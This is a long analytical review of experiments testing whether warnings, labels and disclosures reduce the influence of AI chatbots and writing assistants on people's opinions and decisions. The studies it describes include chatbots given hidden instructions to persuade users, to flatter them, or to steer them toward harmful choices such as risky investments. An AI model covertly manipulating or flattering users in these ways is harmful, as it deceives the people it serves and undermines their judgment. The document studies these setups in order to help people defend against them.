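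The simplest label tells people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) tested such a label on 1,500 adults in the UK in the week before the rule took effect.

Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing this goal. One group first saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content and couldn't skip the card for ten seconds. A banner then reminded them throughout the chat that they were talking to an AI.

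Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The label's true effect is probably smaller than about two points in either direction, probably because the label gave people no new information. Of those who saw no label, 98% knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

In their experiment on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human". It had no detectable effect on anything they measured, including trust in the chatbot and willingness to apologise to someone. Such labels may still be useful on social media posts, where readers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

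### Warnings about flattery and slanted suggestions

The other two banners in that experiment warned about sycophancy. The short one read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the longer one added the statement about harms. Each stayed on screen for all eight turns of a conversation with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

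| Outcome | Effect of the short banner | Effect of the banner with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right about the conflict | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

These effects are in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no banner. Only the first three are statistically significant, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them.

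The figures support a weaker conclusion. The banners reduced people's feeling of being in the right by 0.09 and the chatbot's apparent objectivity by 0.11, a difference far too small to mean anything. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15. They couldn't rule that out for either banner's effect on the feeling of being in the right, where the benefit could be as large as 0.19 or 0.20. They could rule it out for the longer banner's effect on willingness to repair the relationship, but not for the shorter one's.

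Still, any benefit was probably small compared with the harm. Nobody in this experiment talked to a neutral chatbot, so we can't calculate what share of the harm the warnings corrected. For a rough comparison, an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more in the right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than to one that disagreed with them, by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the longer banner removed about 0.14 points, or an eighth of that effect. The upper end of the estimate's range would be a little under a third. Both shares would be larger in a comparison with a neutral chatbot, because the harm would probably be smaller.

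The banners did not change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't change. They cite older research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. They also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

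Warnings did no better in a study of writing assistants by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Like the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, it gave people an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that about three quarters found its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

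PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes a second experiment in which some participants read a warning before they wrote and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. The warning resembled ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in opinion, so the correction share was near 0.

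The debriefing probably failed for a different reason than the warning did. By the time people learned about the bias, they had already written out an argument, partly in their own words, and an argument can still seem convincing to someone who knows where it came from. Similarly, in the shopping experiment, most of the buyers who had kept their book stuck with that choice after learning about the promotion.

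Alerts have worked better for search engines. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) showed people election search results ranked in favour of one candidate. The biased ranking shifted voting preferences by 39.0%, and alerting people to the bias reduced the shift. Alerts may work better here because someone who distrusts the top search results can scroll down to the others, whereas a writer with a one-sided assistant sees only the suggestion it offers. Nobody has tested this explanation.

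### Warnings that reduced a model's influence

In the British experiment, a third group saw the second group's card with much more information added. This included the statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the policy the chatbot would argue for, and the fact that it had instructions to hide its goal. People could also read part of those instructions word for word. During the chat, the banner reminded them of the chatbot's goal.

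Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the group that received the disclosure, about half as much as in the other groups. If nobody's opinion would have changed without the conversation, the correction share is 0.50. About a fifth of the group did not remember the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that, if the disclosure helped only the people who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by 8.6 points, or about two thirds.

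People seem to have resisted by arguing. They reported thinking of more counterarguments, and 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7–8% in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a disclosure and were not detectably angrier.

Some of the reduction could come from participants who were persuaded but didn't like to admit it after reading that the chatbot was trying to change their minds. The experiment can't separate this from real resistance, because participants gave their opinions straight after the conversation and had nothing at stake in their answers.

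A less specific warning also worked in the United States. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The AI argued against each person's initial opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

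Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives. It explained that people can prompt the models "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 1.81 points out of 100 in the first experiment and by 3.23 points in the second, where the reduction was just short of statistical significance.

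Orchinik and Rand combine 32 comparisons from the two experiments and conclude that warnings cut the AI's influence by 48.1%. That figure is an average of percentages. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, and warnings reduced it by an average of 2.06 points, or only 24%. The two percentages differ because the methods give the comparisons different weights.

Some of the 8.42 points may also not have come from the AI. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which would look like persuasion here. If this effect accounts for two of the points, the AI's real influence was 6.42 points and the warnings removed about a third of it. It seems reasonable to estimate that the warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the AI's influence, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as the headline one.

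### A warning about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a warning on diagnoses, which, unlike opinions, have correct answers. They reused the tissue samples from their earlier study, again with a supposed AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Before starting, some participants read on a separate screen that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased.

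The third experiment, with 243 people, is one of the few to include all three conditions that a correction share requires.

| | Errors on the affected samples, with the AI on | Errors on the affected samples, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |
| Correction share | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The warning made little difference while the AI's recommendations were on the screen. Afterwards, it appears to have halved the remaining effect. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between them was nine points, with a margin of error of about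 nine points on each side, so the warning could have removed anywhere from none to all of the remaining effect.

The second experiment, with 198 people, gives clearer evidence. Averaged over its two versions, people who were warned made errors on 17% of the affected samples while using the AI, compared with 30% for those who were not. After they stopped using it, the rates were 14% and 28%. Across both experiments, with more precise results given more weight, the warning reduced the AI's effect by about a third while people were using it and by a little over half afterwards.

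Perhaps people kept copying the recommendations because that was easy, but the warning stopped them from treating those recommendations as lessons in how to classify tissue. The experiments didn't test this.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the same fact. While using the AI, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the affected samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither statement. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend emphasising the error rate, which is sensible, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be chance. Only the students who had read about errors did reliably better than those who had read neither statement, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

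The warning probably helped by making students look at the samples more carefully. Students who had read nothing about accuracy already had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong. They estimated 22%, which was closer to the truth (17%) than the estimates of either informed group (27% and 35%), yet they copied the AI's mistakes most often.

### Why some warnings work better than others

| Influence | What people read | Correction share |
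|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for a policy (UK) | That it is an AI | About 0 |
| Chatbot arguing for a policy (UK) | Its goal, method and instructions | 0.50 |
| Chatbot arguing about politics (US) | That AI may have motives to persuade | About 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Wrong diagnoses, third experiment | That AI can be biased and make errors | 0.10 with the AI on, 0.50 afterwards |
| Slanted writing suggestions | That AI may be wrong or biased | About 0 |
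| Chatbot promoting books | A warning and "Sponsored" labels | 0.14 |
| Flattering chatbot | That it may agree with mistaken people | Unknown, probably small |

The figure for the book-selling chatbot is calculated from the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The neutral outcome is that 20% of choices are sponsored, the share expected by chance.

Researchers have directly varied only what the warning contains. In the British experiment, disclosing the chatbot's goal and instructions worked, but a label identifying the AI did not. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a similar contrast when 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT. A notice that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed made it less persuasive, but a notice that no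 AI is perfectly neutral had no detectable effect.

Warning people that a model may push them towards an answer may work almost as well as telling them which answer. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which answer the AI would argue for. This reduced the change in opinion by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning, which already mentioned motives, persuasion and one-sided evidence. By contrast, the notice about imperfect neutrality that had no effect also included reassurance that companies take steps to reduce bias.

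If motives are what matter, the sycophancy banners may have failed because they described a habit without explaining it. A truthful banner in that experiment could have said that the chatbot had been instructed to take the user's side. The book-selling chatbot counts against this hypothesis. A "Sponsored" label makes the commercial motive about as plain as it can be, yet most people still chose a sponsored book. They may have been used to advertising, or they may have liked the sound of the book and not cared why the chatbot recommended it.

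Another possible explanation is that people find it easier to resist a model that disagrees with them. If a chatbot argues against rent control, someone who supports it probably already knows some arguments in its favour, so a warning only has to remind her to use them. Someone whose chatbot takes her side in a quarrel would have to think of the arguments against her own side. No study here randomly assigned a chatbot to agree or disagree with the user and tested a warning in both cases.

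The indirect evidence is mixed. Warnings about writing assistants failed even though the slanted suggestions moved people's opinions towards the assistant's side, which doesn't fit this explanation well. In the British experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure affected anger or counterarguing differently among people who already supported the policy the chatbot argued for, but they did not report the same test for opinions.

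People don't seem to need a way to check a model's output in order to resist it. In the political experiments, warnings reduced the AI's influence even though participants had little chance to check its claims during the chat. Being able to check may matter more if the goal is to resist the model only when it is wrong. Someone who reads that an AI can be wrong about tissue samples can look at the cells, but someone who reads that a chatbot may be flattering her can't look up her friend's side of the argument.

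Finally, warnings might change what people think of a model more easily than what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret their results this way, but this doesn't fit the other experiments very well, because warnings also changed diagnoses and opinions about policy. In the first American experiment, the measure of opinion included a choice between two charities to receive $100, though the published results don't separate that choice from the survey questions.

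Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers express their results. The British disclosure "halved" persuasion, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The notices about ChatGPT's party bias had effects of about 0.2. The sycophancy banners' effect on feeling in the right was 0.08 or 0.09, with a range extending to about 0.2. The most successful warning was therefore only about three times as effective as one that counts as a failure, and the true difference could be smaller.

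### When the model was right

The experiments so far treated less influence as a success. In the conversations about economics, however, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed GPT-4.1 to argue against six beliefs that most academic economists reject, without inventing evidence. One was the belief that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Economists can be wrong, and some of the six statements oversimplify the debates behind them, but if the economists' view is the standard, the model's influence was beneficial.

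Participants read one of the notices, or none, before a three-round conversation. In the notices about party bias, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version added true but selective facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

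| Notice | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in ChatGPT's influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

Without a notice, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% with the stronger notice. People who read the stronger notice wrote more and argued more, much like the British participants who knew the chatbot's goal. Arguing back can therefore help people keep mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

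The two groups read opposite claims about the same model, and the notices made both less open to persuasion, with no significant difference between the parties. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' position in these conversations, whichever party that position suited. So an accusation of bias can reduce a model's influence even when it gives people no reason to doubt the argument they are reading. A political party that dislikes a model's answers could make such accusations to weaken its influence.

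The stronger notice also reduced people's trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20. The second effect is a drawback, because asking for counterarguments is one way users can protect themselves against a model that agrees too easily. The general warning tested by Orchinik and Rand did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. They take this as a sign that the warning was targeted, but they tested it only against an AI that was trying to change people's opinions, so they can't say whether people would also have resisted good advice.

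### How a warning can do more harm than good

A warning that makes people discount everything a model produces has costs as well as benefits:

**net gain = share of harm removed × total harm − share of benefit removed × total benefit**

Suppose a chatbot has 100 conversations about factual questions. In 90 it moves the user 12 points towards the truth, and in 10 it moves the user 12 points away. The total benefit is 1,080 points and the total harm is 120. A warning that halves the chatbot's influence in every conversation prevents 60 points of harm but also removes 540 points of benefit. For the harm prevented to equal the benefit lost, the warning would have to reduce harm by nine times the percentage by which it reduces benefit.

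If the chatbot misleads people in 60 of 100 conversations, the same warning prevents 360 points of harm and loses 240 points of benefit, so it is worthwhile. An indiscriminate warning therefore makes more sense on a chatbot that a campaign built to persuade people than on a general assistant that is usually right.

People could avoid this trade-off by telling good recommendations from bad ones, but there is little evidence that warnings help them do so. The best data come from the tissue experiments, because the AI there was right five times out of six. In the first experiment, students who received a warning made no more errors than others on the samples where the AI was right. This is weak evidence that they could tell the difference, because people can do the task almost perfectly alone and lose hardly anything by ignoring good recommendations.

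In the third experiment, people without the AI got 13% of one harder type of sample wrong. The AI's correct recommendations reduced this to 3% without the warning and 5% with it. On these figures, the warning removed about a fifth of the AI's help on these samples, but only a tenth of the harm the AI did on samples where it was wrong. Both differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that the warning was damaging, but one experiment can measure a warning's effect on both good and bad advice. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Gaba and colleagues, in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

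A direct test would need four groups, with a chatbot arguing for a true claim in two and a false claim in the other two. One of the two groups hearing each claim would see a warning. If the warning reduced persuasion equally for the true and false claims, it would have made people more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. With 500 people per group, and opinions as variable as in the British experiment, the test would usually detect a difference of about five points between the two reductions.

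Disclosing a goal can also hurt honest persuaders. People who knew the British chatbot's goal rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get the same reaction. A dishonest campaign could avoid it by describing its goal in milder terms, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to disclosures.

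Many tendencies don't come from a goal that anyone could disclose. Nobody told the recruiter's model to favour famous universities, so she could read all of its instructions and find no mention of them. A general notice that the model may be biased wouldn't help her work out which candidates to reconsider, and if she responded by trusting every recommendation less, she would also reject some good ones.

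## How descriptions of a tendency help or fail

A description such as "this model overrates graduates of famous universities, mostly for junior jobs" could help the recruiter more than a notice that the model may be biased, because she would know which applications to reread and which way to adjust. But a longer description takes more effort to read, and it can lead people to trust the model too much. Nobody seems to have tested the same description in both a decision task and a writing task, so the evidence comes from separate experiments on quite different descriptions.

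### Showing writers an AI's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rely less on a writing assistant after seeing an overview of its values. They were concerned that AI suggestions make people's writing sound more Western than intended, so they recruited 149 people, about half in India and half in the United States.

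Each participant wrote two short texts on topics such as a favourite food, a favourite public figure or a request for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. The researchers obtained "the AI's values" by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. Some participants saw the answers as bar charts before they wrote. One chart showed how GPT-4o had rated the importance of family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion.

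| Before writing, participants | Change in the AI's share of the text | Similarity between essays |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions themselves (baseline) | – | 0.53 |
| Saw the AI's values | −35% | 0.46 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | about −17% | 0.58 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | about −9% | 0.60 |

In the baseline group, 36.4% of the final text came from the AI. The two approximate figures are calculated from the results for each country. The paper gives two conflicting versions of one of those results, and the table uses the one that fits the overall average. Identical essays would have a similarity of 1.

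Gao and colleagues conclude that the overview works best when people don't compare the AI's values with their own. The averages fit this conclusion, but only the 35% fall was statistically significant. The effect of showing the AI's values beside the user's own did not differ significantly from that of showing them alone.

The 35% fall is also hard to interpret, because the people who saw only the AI's values differed from the baseline group in two ways. They had seen the charts, and they hadn't just answered 15 questions about themselves. It is fairer to compare the baseline group with the people who answered the same questions and then saw the AI's values. In that comparison, the fall was about 17%, which could be due to chance, and the essays of those who saw the charts were more alike than the baseline group's.

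The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's two texts as independent, but someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably accept many in the next. If the AI's share in a person's two texts correlates at more than about 0.37, even the 35% fall no longer meets the paper's standard for significance.

The essays themselves give the overview more support. People who saw only the AI's values put personal details or specific reasons into 60.3% of their texts, compared with 38.8% in the baseline group. One described a cornbread recipe that other women in a small town "would have done anything to get their hands on". But requests for leave were vague in every group, perhaps because few people want to tell their boss a personal story.

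Gao and colleagues suggest two main explanations for why the comparison with people's own values seemed to weaken the effect. The comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, and so more trustworthy, or people may have seen it as a crude summary of their values, unrelated to the task. They tested neither explanation. The first is doubtful because charts of the AI's values alone also present it as having values. The second is plausible, since a chart about religion and politics gives little guidance on how to describe a favourite meal, but that is equally true of charts with and without the comparison.

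In the same study, people whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. They may have been rejecting values they didn't share. But the analysis did not account for country, and Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. Some other difference between the countries could therefore explain the result.

### Whether relying less means correcting better

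The AI's share of a text counts all suggested characters equally, whether or not they reflect the tendency. Gao and colleagues found that most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the overview, so most of the AI text that people avoided probably had little to do with the values they had read about.

Suppose a woman in Delhi is writing about Diwali. She rejects the AI's suggestions "with my family" and "every year" and types those words herself, but accepts one that calls the festival "our version of Christmas". The AI's share of her text falls, but the most Western phrase remains. To calculate a correction share, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote without AI and readers who rated how Western each text seemed.

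When questions have correct answers, it is easier to tell whether people are relying on a model more appropriately or just relying on it less. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The researchers tried three ways of changing the advice to discourage blind trust, including adding a disclaimer. The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people accept the model's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some cases, people also became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

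People can trust AI less and still be influenced by its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers taught people to be wary of AI as a source. The participants' general trust in AI fell, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before.

### Explaining how an assistant works

A description can also explain how a system works instead of describing its tendencies. In *From Use to Oversight*, 24 people watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant, and another 24 watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it works. The longer video explained, for example, that a language model generates a list of suggestions and that the program filters the list before displaying it. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job.

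Each time participants asked for help, they saw up to five suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar error, such as a verb that didn't agree with its subject, in two of the five. All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors. Yet people who had watched the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors, by 0.67 standard deviations. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

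The researchers suggest that people who feel they understand a system may trust it too much. In support of this, those who saw the longer video found the assistant easier to use. But only 10 of them were native English speakers, compared with 16 in the other group. The researchers found no clear sign that this difference explained the flawed suggestions people accepted, but they don't report checking whether it explained the errors in the finished letters.

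The extra five minutes of video may also have tired people. The group that watched it did worse on an easy question about whether the assistant used AI at all, which the researchers attributed to misreading. An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who learned how the system worked, compared with 22% for the others. The pilot was too small to be conclusive, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the later result.

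The explanation hardly affected how people controlled the text, probably because it had little to do with their choices. They accepted a suggestion when they were stuck, or when it "sounded like something I would write". Knowing that a program filters the suggestions doesn't help with either decision or with spotting a wrong verb.

Neither video seems to have covered the tendency that mattered. It would have been more useful to tell people that two in five suggestions contained an error, usually near the beginning (the researchers had asked for errors in the first eight words). Because people never got such a description, the study shows little about how well they would use one.

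### Teaching people where a model fails

A model that writes good poems may still get simple arithmetic wrong, which may surprise people who have seen the poems. Researchers have tried to prevent such surprises by finding the kinds of question a model often gets wrong and teaching users about them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigates why this approach has not fully succeeded.

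The researchers tested whether models fail at random, which would leave no pattern to teach. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels, such as topic or type, and looked for groups that were large enough to matter and in which the model often made mistakes. They found some, so there are patterns that people could learn.

Another possible explanation was that automatic methods don't find these patterns. The researchers tested this by asking a language model to find them and, separately, by converting the questions into lists of numbers and looking for clusters of similar questions with many errors. The results were mixed, which may explain some of the earlier disappointing results. Users can't be taught a pattern that the method misses, and a wrong description will lead them to check the wrong answers.

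The final possibility was that people did learn the patterns but researchers measured the wrong thing. Earlier work measured how often a person and a model together reached the right answer, while Stringham and colleagues measured how well people could use a pattern to anticipate the model's errors. Teaching people the patterns improved their ability to anticipate errors but not joint accuracy.

The two results are compatible, because several things have to happen before knowledge of a pattern improves the final answer:

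**gain in accuracy = share of questions that fit the pattern × share of those the person answers herself × (her accuracy − the model's accuracy)**

Suppose 10% of questions fit a pattern, and the model gets 40% of those right. A user recognises every question that fits but answers only half of them herself, and she gets 60% of those right. This raises overall accuracy by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one percentage point. An experiment would need thousands of answers to detect that gain, even though she has learned the pattern perfectly.

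Joint accuracy is still a valid measure if the aim is to get more answers right, and by that measure the teaching achieved a gain of one percentage point. But measuring both shows where correction fails. In this example, the user could gain more by acting on what she knows, while further teaching would help only if it also made her better at the questions.

For the recruiter, an equivalent pattern would be that her model favours famous universities most for a certain kind of job. This would be harder to find because shortlists, unlike the datasets, don't have correct answers. Someone would first have to run the paired applications through the model for many kinds of job.

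### Labelling manipulation during a conversation

The largest effect of a description so far comes from an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments.

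In the version with disclosures, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). After a short tutorial, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might affect them and its possible hidden aim. They could also open a summary of the conversation.

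Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing without disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. If no ratings would have changed without the chatbot, the correction share is 0.78, the highest for any warning or description covered here.

The true share could be even higher, because participants discussed statements they had rated relatively low, and low ratings tend to rise a little the second time anyway. If this accounts for three points of the rise in each group, the disclosures removed 12.0 of the chatbot's 12.3 points of influence. The share could also be lower, because some people may have been reluctant to admit that an openly manipulative chatbot had changed their minds.

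Some of the effect may also have come from the chatbot rather than the users. It had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so someone who objected to one reply was likely to face less pressure in the next. Many real systems might not back off in this way.

The disclosures lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, and their intentions to act on its advice by a smaller amount, 0.52. People's confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points in both groups.

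Smith and colleagues also classified the messages of people who saw the disclosures. People carried on without resisting in 40.5% of messages, argued with the content of a reply in 28.4%, and confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, though this doesn't prove that resisting protected anyone. The researchers did not classify messages from the group without disclosures, so it is unclear whether the disclosures made people argue more.

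The experiment tested all parts of the interface together, so the notice after the third reply might have produced most of the effect by itself. The experiment could have tested this with a third group that saw only the notice. With about 240 people in each group, that comparison would usually detect a difference of around six points, or half of the interface's total effect.

Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show whether people with labels would still take good advice. The labels were unusually accurate because the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the text. When the researchers tried this on 100 replies, two people agreed only moderately about which tactics were present, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

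### When more detail increases trust in wrong answers

The labels gave people reasons to doubt a reply, but many other details that accompany an answer are reasons to believe it, and a model can supply those for wrong answers too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. They relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

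A calculation shows why these details differ. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If every answer comes with an explanation, the presence of one shouldn't change those odds. But suppose that explanations contradict themselves in 25% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who notices a contradiction should divide the odds by five, which lowers the probability that the answer is right from 80% to 44%. If she looks carefully and finds none, the probability rises from 80% to 84%.

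Explanations can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model, as GPT-4's did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Average prediction accuracy rose slightly in that study, but the gain came from follow-up questions built around specific changes in wording or context. When language models wrote the follow-up questions, accuracy hardly changed, staying between 46% and 58%.

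People may not study the details. Gao and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) to argue that explanations reduce overreliance only if something makes people engage with them. In Smith and colleagues' design interviews for their interface, participants rarely used a side panel listing every tactic so far and found the amount of information overwhelming, but they did read the small tags. One participant said they had had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

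Some people would rather not have a description at all. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collects users' reasons for and against seeing the instructions behind a chatbot. One reason for seeing them was to check whether the chatbot's stated values conflicted with the user's own, and one reason against was that the user preferred to judge the chatbot by using it. Judging by use is reasonable for tendencies that show in a single reply, but not for one like the recruiter's.

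### Which features of a description matter

These descriptions differ in at least four ways, so comparing their results can't show which feature made the difference.

| Description | What it specifies | When people see it | Examples | Connection to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's values | Broad values | Before writing | None | None, or the user's own values |
| How an assistant works | Its mechanism | Before writing | How input changes suggestions | None |
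| AI's effects on writing | Particular effects | Before editing and before choosing a text | None | Effects that writers tend to like or dislike |
| Labels on manipulation | The tactic and the phrase | During the conversation | The chatbot's own replies | The hidden aim and its possible harm |

Researchers have tested the effect of a description's specificity on its own, at least for short warnings. Those experiments suggest that extra detail may help only when the general warning fails to convey that the model could be steering people. Karny and colleagues found that charts of trait scores, which also give specific information, improved people's predictions, but nobody compared the charts with a general description.

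Researchers have studied the timing of descriptions less. Notices about slanted writing suggestions failed whether people saw them before or after the task, but no experiment here compared one group given a description before the task with another given the same description during it. Banners about sycophancy had little effect even though they stayed on screen throughout the conversation, so showing a description at the right moment isn't enough by itself.

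Nobody has isolated the effect of examples either. The closest evidence comes from people who see a model's mistakes first-hand. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which students learned the right answer after each round, an unhelpful assistant persuaded 56% of them in the first round and 35% in the fourth. Afterwards, they gave it a higher rating for how often it was wrong than students gave a helpful assistant (5.6 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But students were no more accurate after the final conversation than before it (47% against 51%). The examples had taught them how often the assistant was wrong, which is less useful than being able to tell when it is wrong.

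Two experiments varied how the description connected to what the user cares about, and neither found a clear benefit. One was the comparison between the AI's values and the user's own. The other was Röttger and colleagues' test of notices, which found no detectable difference between naming effects that writers generally welcome and naming effects they generally dislike.

Both connections were loose, though. The values chart was unrelated to the meal or festival a person was describing, and the notices covered AI writing in general rather than the paragraph on the screen. A closer connection for the job applicant would be a list of the claims in her letter that the model had strengthened, each beside her original wording. She could then restore "helped to run" without having to remember it, and keep the changes she liked. A program could produce much of that list by comparing the two versions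 of the letter, but only because she had written a first version herself.
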